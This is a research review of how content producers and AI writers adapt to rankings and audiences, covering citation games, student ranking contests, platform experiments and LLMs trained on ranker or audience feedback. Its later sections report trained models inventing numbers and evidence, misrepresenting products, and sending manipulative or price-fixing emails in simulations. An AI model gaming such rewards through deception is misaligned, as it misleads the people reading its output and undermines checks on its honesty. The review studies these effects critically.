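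When an AI system builds its answer from publishers' pages, a publisher that changes its page also changes the answer it is trying to match, whereas in ordinary search the query stays fixed. Suppose three pages are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a line, the answer is their average, and the system cites only the closest page. The answer is at 0.5, so the middle publisher gets the citation. If the publisher at 0.8 moves to 0.4, the answer shifts to 0.37 and that publisher gets the citation instead, even though the middle publisher's page hasn't changed. The middle publisher can win the citation back by moving to 0.3, which shifts the answer to 0.3. Its rival can then take the citation again by moving to 0.25, which shifts the answer to 0.25. If 0.5 was the best answer, users now get a worse one.

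Dekel and colleagues compare three ways of assigning citations:

- If only the closest page gets cited, there may be no equilibrium, and publishers in the simulations rarely settled.
- If closer pages get smoothly larger shares (a softmax rule), publishers can still cycle when the rule strongly favors the closest page. With a milder version and an answer based on all the pages, every simulation settled.
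- If a page's share falls in proportion to its squared distance from the answer, relative to the other pages' average, publishers are certain to settle, provided that the answer draws on every publisher's page.

That last condition is plausible for a specialist subject with five publishers, but not for the web, where a system picks a few pages out of millions. The proportional rule is also stable partly because it limits how much a publisher can gain from a better page. With five publishers, even a perfect page can get at most 40% of the citations.

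Stability was not always best for users. In simulations with five publishers, citing only the closest page usually produced the most relevant answers and citations, even though the publishers rarely stopped rewriting their pages and had the highest costs. This was not the case when the answer relied entirely on publishers' pages, as in the example with three pages. The simulations measured relevance as closeness between points, so they cannot show whether the answers were true.

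### Competing with the answer itself

Other publishers earn their money from readers and gain nothing from a citation. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, model producers who sell information in competition with a free AI summary. Each producer divides a limited capacity between information that all readers value, such as whether a new food is safe, and information for particular tastes, such as whether it suits a sustainable lifestyle. If a share x goes to common information, the content's value to a reader is proportional to

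γ√x + √(1 − x) cos d,

where γ is the weight readers put on common information and d is the angle between the reader's taste and the producer's target. The AI is equally useful to everyone. Its reliability is the probability that it gets the facts right, and readers can't tell when it has failed.

With two producers and γ = 1, their formulas give three regimes.

| AI reliability | Effect on producers | Readers who use the AI | Capacity spent on common information |
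|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.15 | None | 0% | 71% |
| 0.15 to 0.42 | Lower prices | 0% | 71% |
| 0.50 | Lost readers | 22% | 63% |
| 0.65 | Lost readers | 63% | 53% |

In the middle regime, a producer's most loyal readers benefit first. They had the poorest alternative and paid the most, so they are the first who can credibly threaten to leave for the AI. In the top regime, readers between the two producers' targets leave. The producers had offered common information partly to attract those readers, so they gain less from offering it once those readers have gone.

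Liu and Zhu call this shift polarization, although the producers don't adopt new or more extreme positions. As the AI takes nearly all the readers, the share of common information falls toward 50%, which in this example is the mix that a perfectly matched reader would want, so the remaining readers get content that suits them better. The effect is smaller when there are more producers. With four, the share would start at 55% and could fall by only five percentage points.

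The danger is greater if the AI depends on the same producers for its facts. In an extension where the AI becomes more reliable as producers publish more common information, they have a further reason to cut back, because doing so weakens the AI as a competitor. They may cut back before losing any readers. Liu and Zhu keep the number of producers fixed, so they do not consider what happens if some close.

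### Where the predictions differ

The models disagree about whether human work survives mostly because they make different assumptions about the AI's supply of knowledge. In Yao and colleagues' model, human work survives because the AI is worthless without current human content. In Chaimanowong's model, it survives without a bonus only if the AI neglects something that enough users want. In Luo and colleagues' model, photographers stay on the site but may sell nothing. Evidence on how quickly AI output gets worse without new human work would help decide between these predictions. The rate probably differs between news, which goes out of date in hours, and recipes, which don't.

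The models also differ on whether content becomes more varied. Producers whose income comes from readers move away from the AI, toward niche topics in Yao and colleagues' simulations and toward loyal readers' tastes in Liu and Zhu's model. But publishers whose income comes from citations gain by moving toward one another under Dekel and colleagues' proportional rule, when the AI's answer is an average of three or more pages. A health site with paying subscribers might therefore specialize, while one that depends on citations might repeat what the answer already contains. A site with both kinds of income would have to choose between these strategies.

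In all of these models, the AI is a passive source of content. None of them includes an AI writer trained to rank highly, which could search for whatever the ranker rewards instead of producing a random or average item.

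## Experiments with human writers and creators

Experiments with people test whether producers respond to rankings as the models predict. In writing contests, researchers can read every draft. On live platforms, they can change how much attention real creators get, but they usually count the creators' uploads without examining the content.

### The ranking contests

For *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues ran a contest among 52 students in a university course on search. Each student competed for three searches, such as "used car parts" or "cheap internet", usually against four others. For each search, the students received an example of a relevant page and wrote a plain text of up to 150 words. A ranking algorithm ordered the competing texts, and the students saw the order and could revise their texts before the next round.

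The students did not know how the ranker worked. It used LambdaMART, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to weigh features such as how often the search words appeared and how varied the vocabulary was. At first, the winner of each round received two-thirds of a point of exam credit and everyone else a third. Many students stopped making real changes even when they were losing, so from the fifth round the researchers awarded a full point for first place, two-thirds for second, one-third for third place and nothing below that.

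Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues later ran a contest in which each text competed on three searches about the same topic (*Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries*, 2024). Each group had two or three students and two or three bots, and the students didn't know that bots were competing. Some students competed in contests ranked by BERT, a language model that scores how well a text answers a search.

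| | Raifer and colleagues | Nachimovsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 52 | 84 |
| Rounds | 8 | 10 |
| Task | 31 single searches | 30 topics with three searches each |
| Ranker | LambdaMART, 25 features | LambdaMART with 9 features, or BERT |
| Reward | Exam credit, by rank | Course bonus, by the middle of three ranks |
| Exact copies | Ranked last | Earned nothing |
| AI writing tools | No | In two of the four versions |

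In the 2017 contest, all but two students won at least one round, and nobody won more than 11 of a possible 24. Most students never held first place for more than three rounds in a row.

### Losers copy the winner

Raifer and colleagues looked at texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning one. On many features, these texts had moved toward the level of the earlier winners, whether they started above or below it. The winners changed little.

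Copying the winner makes sense for a writer who doesn't know the ranking rule. Suppose a text that uses the search phrase six times beats one that uses it twice. If scores rise up to some ideal number of uses and fall beyond it, then four uses must score better than two, one use must score worse, and ten might be too many, so moving toward the winner is the safe choice. The contest's ranker was more complicated than this, but the students behaved as if it worked this way.

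Copying the last winner also seemed to help students win. Raifer and colleagues trained a program to predict which of the losing students would win the next round, using only the changes in their texts and the similarity to the last winner. It correctly classified 88% of texts as winners or losers, while assuming that every text would lose would have been right for 75%. Texts that had become more like the last winner were more likely to win.

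Neither result quite proves that the students were copying. A winning text must have the features that the ranker scores highly, so it will resemble earlier winners even if its author has never read them. To show that writers imitate the top-ranked text, researchers have to control which text is ranked first.

*Driving the Herd* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2021) reports a study with 100 students and 240 contests of five rounds each. In some contests, the researchers put a text of their own in first place regardless of its score. For the search "barbados", for example, the planted text might describe the country's flag or its tourist attractions. The students' texts became much more similar to the planted text than to the one on the other subject, which they had not seen. When the planted text was very short, students wrote shorter texts, and when it was irrelevant to the topic, their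 texts became less relevant too. Since the planted texts' rank did not depend on their score, the ranker's scoring alone can't explain the resemblance.

Five rounds may be too few to show whether the effect lasts. Goren and colleagues point out that writers would eventually notice that imitating the planted text did not improve their rank. In other contests, the researchers changed the ranker to favor one subject, without telling the students. This moved the texts further toward the chosen subject than planting did, probably because imitation now also improved a writer's rank.

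### What copying does to variety

When authors who used to write about the history of Barbados switch to its flag, readers interested in the history have less to read. In the contests with planted texts on narrow subjects, the students' texts became much less relevant to the overall topic by the third round and recovered only partly afterwards. A search engine can cause such shifts by accident. If a small bias in its ranker puts a short page first, other authors may shorten theirs, and the bias then affects the pages as well as the ranking.

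In the 2017 contest, texts that went on to win repeated the search words more and used a narrower vocabulary. Raters also judged fewer texts relevant as the rounds went on, but the contest rules caused part of that decline. To stop students from submitting the example page with small edits, the researchers told them from the second round on to make their texts different from it, and gave this difference as much weight as the ranker's ordering. Students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material, which is clearly gaming but isn't evidence about copying.

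Texts in the later contest became longer and used a more varied vocabulary, especially under LambdaMART. Nachimovsky and colleagues suggest that students competing for three searches tried to cover all three, while those competing for one focused on it. The contests also differed in their rankers and instructions, so the number of searches may not be the only reason.

The ranker affected how many different texts could succeed. Under LambdaMART, about two-thirds of the winning texts came first for all three searches. Under BERT, fewer than 9% did, and nearly two-thirds won only one search. Students under BERT therefore had several winners to imitate, but the bonus discouraged them from specializing because it was one divided by the median of a text's three ranks. A text that came first for one search and fifth for the other two earned 0.2 points, while a text that came second for all three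 earned 0.5. One student noticed that two good ranks were enough and told an AI tool to concentrate on two of the searches. The contest therefore can't show whether writers would specialize if they earned a separate bonus for each search.

Students who could use AI tools wrote texts that were less similar to the previous round's texts, both winning and losing. They still copied, though sometimes indirectly through their prompts. Of 44 collected prompts, 24 included a text that had won the previous round. Quality did not decline. At least four of five raters judged 71% of the texts from these contests to be valid content rather than spam or keyword stuffing, compared with 61% from the contests without AI tools.

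*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) also reports copying in contests among people, among AI agents, and between people and agents. Researchers have varied the number of people as well. For instance, *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes a contest with two students and three planted documents per search.

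Students were probably more inclined to copy than publishers are. They had no readers to disappoint, no reputation to protect, and only a few bonus points at risk. Many also put in little effort. In the contest with three searches, only 847 of the 2,520 submitted texts were distinct. A newspaper that rewrote its articles to resemble a rival's could lose subscribers, which might deter it even if its search rank improved.

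### When creators share an audience

Platforms can experiment on creators with real audiences, but those audiences overlap, so boosting some creators takes views from others. Suppose 100 creators get ten views a day each and make videos in proportion to their views. The platform randomly chooses 50 of them and gives their videos 1.5 times the usual weight. If total views stay at 1,000, the chosen creators now get 12 each and the others get 8. The chosen creators make 50% more videos than the rest, so the boost appears to increase output substantially. But if the platform then boosts all 100, each creator gets ten views again and total output is the same as before the experiment.

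If the platform boosted only one of the 100 creators, the other 99 would lose almost nothing, so they would be a fair comparison group. But the result would still not predict what happens when the platform boosts everyone.

LinkedIn, the professional network, faced this difficulty when it changed its feed to encourage people to post. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe a ranker that considers what a reaction is worth to the creator as well as what the post is worth to the reader. A post's score is

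α × (value to the reader) + (1 − α) × p × C,

where p is the probability that the reader will react, C is the value of a reaction to the creator, and α sets how much the reader's side counts. In the first version, a simple heuristic, C is e^(−a) for a creator who expects a reactions. A creator who expects none has a C of 1, and one who expects three has a C of 0.05. The ranker therefore helps people whose posts usually get little response.

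LinkedIn tested the new ranking rule on ego clusters, each made up of one member and that member's connections. If the member is Maya, LinkedIn changes the ranking in her connections' feeds but not in her own, then measures whether she posts more. Other members' connections keep the old ranking for comparison. Because the new rule applies to every post in her connections' feeds, Maya can lose attention to creators whom the rule helps more, so she gets roughly the attention she would get if LinkedIn launched the rule for everyone.

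The heuristic raised the number of retained creators (people who posted in one period and again in the next) by 5.26% compared with a ranker that ignored creators' interests (p = 0.02). LinkedIn had chosen α so that measures of readers' activity stayed about the same. The attention the heuristic directed to creators seems to have kept some of them posting while making little difference to readers.

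A later version estimated C from data, using a model that predicted how likely each person was to post in the next week and how much one more reaction would raise that likelihood. People who visited LinkedIn about once a month were much more sensitive to feedback than those who visited daily. Compared with the heuristic, this version raised the number of people whose public contributions got a timely response by 4.9% (p = 0.03) and total reshares by 12% (p = 0.04). It also raised the number of retained creators by another 3.5%, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.19). Tu and colleagues report several measures, so one or two of the significant results may also be due to chance.

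Each ego cluster uses many people to measure one, so the experiment can detect only large effects. Clusters also overlap. If 50 of Maya's 200 connections belong to the cluster of someone in the control group and keep the old ranking, Maya gets only about three-quarters of the treatment, and the experiment underestimates the effect. Most of the creators who compete with her are also still under the old ranking, so the experiment doesn't measure what might happen if they all posted more after a full launch, leaving less attention for each post.

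The LinkedIn experiment measured how much people posted but not what they posted, so a person could count as a retained creator by writing either a short comment on someone's new job or a careful article.

### Experiments on video platforms

On a short-video app, strangers make up much of a creator's audience, so there is no obvious cluster of viewers to treat. One alternative is to randomize creators directly and accept some spillover. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang) analyzes a 2022 experiment in which a large Asian platform gave extra weight to the videos of randomly chosen creators. The analysis covers small creators, those with fewer than 1,000 followers, who made up about 99% of all creators on the platform.

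The chosen creators received 266% more exposure than the control group and uploaded 5.87% more videos. They uploaded on 2.89% more days, replied more often to comments on their videos, and gained new followers almost four times as fast. Hu, Huang and Zhang report that video quality did not fall. The experiment measured how much the creators made, how good it was and how much effort they put in, but not whether they changed subjects or styles.

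The effect on output is small for such a large boost, at about 3% more videos for each doubling of exposure. Many small creators may post for friends or for fun and care little about reaching strangers. A temporary boost may also understate the effect of a permanent one, because creators have little reason to buy a better camera for an audience that could disappear next month. The response was stronger among small creators who were already more popular, perhaps because they had more hope of building an audience.

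Even this figure could be too high because of spillover, since the control creators competed for the same viewers. If they lost views and made fewer videos as a result, the gap between the groups would exceed the true gain. To give every small creator the same boost, a platform would have to take much attention away from popular creators.

That could reduce how much people watch. In a second experiment, the platform stopped recommending half of small creators' videos to some viewers. Those viewers watched 0.33% more on average. The most active viewers watched less, apparently because they missed the variety, while less active viewers watched more.

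Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, tested the opposite change on another large video platform. For eight days in January 2021, the platform hid the videos of a random 15% of its most popular creators from a tenth of its users, while another tenth saw the usual recommendations. The analysis covers 100,000 users from the two groups who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month.

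Treated users saw creators who were about 26% less popular than those the control group saw. The treated users spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations. People who watch less have more time to make videos, and people who see less popular creators may feel that their own videos could succeed. The experiment can't separate the two, but if only time matters, any feed that reduced watching time would raise uploads.

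Zeng and colleagues also measured the likes, comments and shares that the uploaded videos received over the next two years, and found no significant difference. They use engagement as a stand-in for quality, but note that the comparison is imperfect because the treatment affected who uploaded anything. Like the other experiments on live platforms, theirs shows a change in how much people made, but its measures would not necessarily reveal a change in subject, such as a switch from dance to cooking.

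The treatment changed what people watched but not how the algorithm ranked their own videos, so it tests whether popular creators discourage others rather than how creators respond to a reward. If the same creators were hidden from all users, however, they would lose most of their audience and might post less or leave.

The boosts on LinkedIn and the short-video platform gave creators more attention without requiring them to make a different kind of content. The student contests remain the better evidence on how a ranking affects what people make, despite their low stakes. To test this effect on its own creators, a platform would have to reward a particular kind of content for only some of them, then compare what the two groups made.

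### What tests on users miss

Platforms more often randomize users, which avoids the problem of dividing up creators but gives creators little reason to adapt. For example, a new ranker might give captioned videos 20% more views, and creators might add captions only if doing so raises their total views by at least 5%. While the platform tests the ranker on 5% of users, captions raise a creator's total views by only 1%, so no one adds them. After a full launch, everyone adds captions because the gain is 20%.

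Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a possible real case. A platform changed the format of its thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise each item in a feed, and launched the new format for different groups of users in two phases. A test on users before each launch found no significant effect on the main measures, but those measures improved after each launch. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators had replaced their thumbnails with ones that suited the new format. They also suggest that items that looked good in it attracted more engagement, which led the algorithm to show them more.

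They do not give the size of the improvement or separate the two explanations. The second phase also raises a doubt about the first explanation. If creators had updated their thumbnails after the first launch, the test before the second launch should have benefited from the better ones, but it showed no improvement. The explanation could still hold if the second group of users mostly saw the work of other creators. Zheng and Zhao report a similar pattern for changes to ranking formulas, which produced small gains in tests and larger ones after launch, but creators' responses are again only one possible cause.

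They propose training each version of an algorithm only on data from its own test group. This prevents the old algorithm's data from favoring the old algorithm, but it is expensive and doesn't give creators any more reason to adapt. They also recommend expanding a test in stages, including one where half of users get the new version, and checking whether the measured effect grows.

In the caption example, a test on half of users would raise a captioned video's views by 10%, enough to persuade creators to add captions. But creators usually make one version of a video for everyone, so users with the old ranker would see the captions too. If captions made people watch longer, watching time would rise in both groups, and the difference between the groups would not include that gain. The platform would have to compare watching time before and after creators adapted, but a school holiday or a rival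 app's failure could cause the same rise.

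## Experiments with AI writers trained to win rankings and audiences

Many students in the ranking contests put in little effort. An AI writer can revise its text in every round, and its developers can train it directly on the rankings it receives. The theoretical models of AI content did not include this kind of writer.

### From an editing bot to contests between AI agents

*Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes an early example, a bot that in each round replaced one sentence of its document with a sentence from a document that had ranked higher. Its designers had trained it on 3,399 possible swaps in texts from the 2017 student contest. Each swap had two grades from 0 to 4, one for the places it gained (r) and one for how hard it was for people to spot (c). The designers combined these as 2rc/(r + c), which favors swaps that do reasonably well on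 both. For example, a swap with r = 2 and c = 2 scores 2, higher than the 1.6 for a swap with r = 4 and c = 1.

The bot competed on 15 searches, each time against two students and two older student texts. After one edit, its average rank improved from 3.1 to 2.7, while the students' worsened from 3.2 to 3.4. Fifteen searches are too few to rule out chance, but the bot also did significantly better than students in a larger test on texts from the 2017 contest. Raters judged 14 of the bot's 15 edited texts high quality. When the bot kept editing, quality fell in every round, partly because nothing stopped it from inserting the same sentence twice.

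Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, can rewrite a whole document, so researchers can now run ranking contests without students. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which four or five LLM agents start from the same document and compete for rank on one search over 30 rounds. After each round, the agents see the ranking and their rivals' texts, then revise their own. They are given instructions but no special training. All the agents in a game use the same small model and differ only in an assigned persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

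Like students, the agents copied winners, and their texts were more alike than those in a student contest with the same ranker. With Google's Gemma 2 model, only about half of the five texts in a round ended up distinct, and the rest were exact copies. Some of the similarity comes from the design, since five copies of one model are likely to write alike. Telling agents not to copy led to more distinct texts but lowered the texts' quality and relevance in most rounds. Raters gave the agents' winning texts between 2.3 and 2.7 points out of 3 for quality, compared with about 2.1 for the students' winners. Mordo and colleagues found that the choice of LLM affected the course of a contest more than the choice of ranker did.

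The best agent in each game won 1.4 times an equal share of the rounds, while the best student won 2.6 times an equal share. If luck alone decided every round, the luckiest of four authors would win about 1.4 times an equal share over 30 rounds and 1.8 times over the seven rounds that the students played. The agents were therefore evenly matched, whereas some students were better or more motivated than others. An agent needs something its rivals lack to stay ahead of them, and training can provide it.

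### Training on the ranker's feedback

Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained small LLMs to win these contests. The name stands for reinforcement learning from ranker feedback. The training data are pairs of texts, one that ranked first and one that ranked last for the same search, and there are two ways of making them:

- In the static method, the model writes a text for each of 450 searches and revises it five times without seeing any rivals. The ranker orders the five versions.
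- In the dynamic method, five copies of the model compete on each search and react to each other's texts. The pair comes from the third or fourth round.

Training then makes the model more likely to write texts like the first and less likely to write texts like the last. The method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ),

where w is the first-ranked text, l is the last-ranked one, π is a text's probability under the model being trained and π₀ its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If w becomes twice as likely as before and l half as likely, it falls to 0.63. (The researchers used a variant that gives pairs different weights.) The model never sees the ranker's scores or code. The reward depends only on rank, so accuracy and usefulness count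 only as far as the ranker happens to favor them.

In the test, one trained agent competed against four untrained agents for 30 rounds on each of 50 new searches. An agent with no advantage would win 20% of rounds.

| Trained model | Training data | Wins against other models | Best rival | Wins against untrained copies of itself | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Static | 29% | 20% | 58% | 17% |
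| Mistral | Dynamic | 60% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| Gemma | Dynamic | 34% | 19% | 54% | 15% |
| Qwen | Dynamic | 33% | 18% | 49% | 16% |
| Llama | Dynamic | 24% | 24% | 59% | 14% |

Training clearly helps an agent beat untrained copies of the same model. Against other models, Mistral's 60% is exceptional, and Llama did no better than its best rival. For Mistral, training on dynamic data worked far better than training on static data, which Mordo and colleagues take as evidence that an agent has to learn how rivals behave as well as what ranks well. In a separate test, the best agent won 65% of rounds whether it faced four or seven untrained copies. But its advantage shrank during a contest as the untrained agents made their texts more like the winning ones.

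A publisher usually cannot train an AI writer on the search engine's own ranker, so what the writer learns from another ranker has to carry over. The Mistral agent in the table trained on E5, a ranker that compares the meaning of a text with that of the search. Its win rate fell from 60% to between 27% and 29% on three rankers it had not trained on, and on one of them its lead over the best rival was not statistically significant. Another Mistral agent, trained on a similar ranker called Contriever, did much better, winning 44% to 58% of the time on unfamiliar rankers. Its best result was on Okapi BM25, an older formula that mainly counts matching words. It is unclear why training on one ranker transfers better than training on another. Keeping a ranker secret therefore gives a search engine some protection, but a publisher who trains on a freely available ranker may still gain an edge.

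The researchers also tested the trained agent against people by inserting its edits into one round of a past student contest. On average, it gained 27% of the places it could have gained, compared with 9% for the students. The original document supported about 41% of the sentences in the agent's texts, compared with 79% for the students' texts. Unsupported sentences may still be true, since the measure counts any added fact as unsupported. In this test, an untrained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the trained one, did about as well in rank and changed the content far less. It gained 30% of the possible places, and the original supported 94% of its sentences.

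### Training on an audience

These contests measure whether a text wins, but show little about how a writer might distort the truth to win. El and Zou (2025) study this in *Moloch's Bargain* by replacing the ranker with a simulated audience. The title refers to gaining competitive success by giving up safe behavior.

The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

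OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas, including film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two texts that the AI writer had written from the same source, commented on them and chose one. The personas did not have the source, so they could not check claims against it.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the text that most personas chose, along with the reasoning that preceded it. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each persona said. The loss is

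−log π(m* | a) − Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂),

where a is the source, m₁ and m₂ are the two texts, m* is the preferred one with its reasoning, and tᵢ is the comment of persona i. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

Both methods made the models more successful with new sources. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was against its untrained version.

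| | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

To look for harm, El and Zou had a stronger model, GPT-4o, answer a yes-or-no question (a "probe") about each text. The next table gives the share of texts that the probes flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

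| Probe | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
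| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The number of Llama's posts containing disinformation fell from about 80 to 57, although training made its posts more popular too. The abstract also combines numbers from different runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported beside it comes from Llama with text feedback. The election figures mix the two models.

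Some of the increases are too small to mean much individually. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose 57%, but only from about 9 pitches to 15, which could easily be chance. El and Zou averaged three runs of each probe, which reduces noise in the probe but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. In a simple comparison of proportions, only the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is clearly beyond chance. The consistent direction of the results is more persuasive than any single number, since the rate rose under both methods in nine of the ten combinations of model and probe.

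The disinformation probe is also narrower than its name suggests, because it flags only numbers that are not in the source. It rightly flags a post that reports 80 deaths in a bombing when the article says at least 78. But it would also flag "more than 80 years of history" in a post about a tournament that the article dates to 1928, and it would miss an invented quotation. El and Zou compared each of the five probes with human labels on 20 texts. Four probes matched the labels on 18 texts and the fifth on 16. Twenty texts is a small sample for such rare behavior. If a probe wrongly flagged one clean post in a hundred, those errors would make up more than half of Qwen's starting rate of 1.66%.

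El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models usually won by more than they had with the first audience, but the harm was less consistent. On average, populist language rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, while election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Qwen's sales pitches fit poorly with the idea of a bargain in which models become more successful by becoming less honest. With the first audience, misrepresentation rose although the pitches barely became more successful. With the second, text feedback raised their win rate by 7.8 points, but misrepresentation rose only from 1.17% to 1.23%.

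### What a simulated audience can show

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Across 49 products, 38 participants compared a pitch from the untrained model with one from the model trained with text feedback, and said which made them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, even though each person made about 24 of them.

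The check shows that people found the new pitches more appealing, but not that they rewarded deception. The probe flagged 2.6% of this model's pitches, so a set of 49 would contain only one or two. Misleading claims also explain little of Llama's 5.9-point gain among simulated customers. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, this would account for only 0.3 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives up to 3.1 of 7.5 points, so invented numbers might have helped there.

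Participants had to choose one of two pitches, whereas a real shopper can leave. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) examined 2,790 conversations between an LLM sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in each conversation, Chen had an LLM write the customer's next message and compared it with the real one. The simulation matched the eventual buyers well but not the others. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers kept considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested did little to fix this. A writer trained on such an audience would overestimate how well pressure works.

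Results can also depend on which simulator researchers use. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites a sales benchmark on which models' scores under two simulated audiences correlated at only 0.24. On disinformation, Choi and Youn (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found that simulated survey respondents overstate the link between believing a false claim and sharing it, and largely ignore the influence of a person's social network. El and Zou's personas likewise judge each post on their own, without friends who might correct it. These objections are weaker when the customer is an AI assistant, because the simulated audience then resembles the real one.

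### Competition or imperfect feedback

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but their experiment does not vary the amount of competition. During training, the model's two texts compete only with each other, and no rival adapts to them. A monopolist who tried two pitches on its customers and kept the better one would train its model in the same way. The training does, however, use an audience that cannot check the facts, so nothing forces the AI writer to make up for gaming with quality. Creators in the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues had to do so because users noticed the gaming in time.

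In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade without a rival. The models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and tried to convince a juror played by another LLM. The reward was essentially the rise in the juror's belief that the accused was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented claims easier to identify than in a sales pitch.

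When the juror started out skeptical, training raised the smaller model's average effect on the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. This kind of harm can therefore occur without competition. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and logical argument all tended to go with larger shifts in belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Not all the inventions were deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, the models made more mistakes the longer they had trained.

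Competition may still add harm of its own. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analyzed 2,583 emails between LLM agents that ran rival vending machine businesses for a simulated year. Although nobody had trained the agents for this contest or told them to deceive, 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. The odds of such an email were 1.65 times as high when the agent was replying to one, and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. *MemeEconomy* (2026) reports that all ten models it tested behaved worse under simulated economic pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The higher odds in replies suggest that misconduct can spread between rivals, which a model trained alone would not experience. But the email study is observational and has no comparison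 emails from agents without competitors, so it can't show how much of the 12.6% is due to competition. A direct test would train writers with the same feedback while varying the number of rivals, then repeat this with an audience that can look up the source.

### Attempts to reduce the harm

El and Zou found these increases even when they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Wei and colleagues tested stronger measures. Before the models were trained for persuasion, a prompt defining acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced the unacceptable ones by 6% to 14%, and training on honest examples reduced them by 16% to 45%. Both effects faded with persuasion training. Models taught to recognize invented claims did so almost perfectly, but they still used about as many unacceptable tactics per trial as models without that training.

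Changing the reward was more effective. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each unacceptable tactic that an LLM judge found. A speech that raises the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.9 with two such tactics earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, less than the 0.3 earned by an honest speech that raises it to 0.4. The penalty cut the number of unacceptable tactics by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness grew by only about a quarter, compared with at least three-quarters without the penalty. Combining the penalty with honest examples from a stronger model gave a better balance between persuasiveness and honesty. The combination worked better against coercive language than against distortion of the facts. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the judge that imposed the penalty also counted the tactics afterwards, so a model could score well by learning to use tactics this judge misses.

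*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also reports that the effect of training depended on what it rewarded. One model deceived customers in 21% of cases before further training, in 23% to 25% after training that favored the business, and in 17% to 18% after training that favored honesty. A company that gains from the deception has little reason to train for honesty. Providers can refuse some training requests. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's job on election speeches as unsafe, though it accepted their jobs on sales and social media. But anyone can train an open model such as Llama on their own computers.

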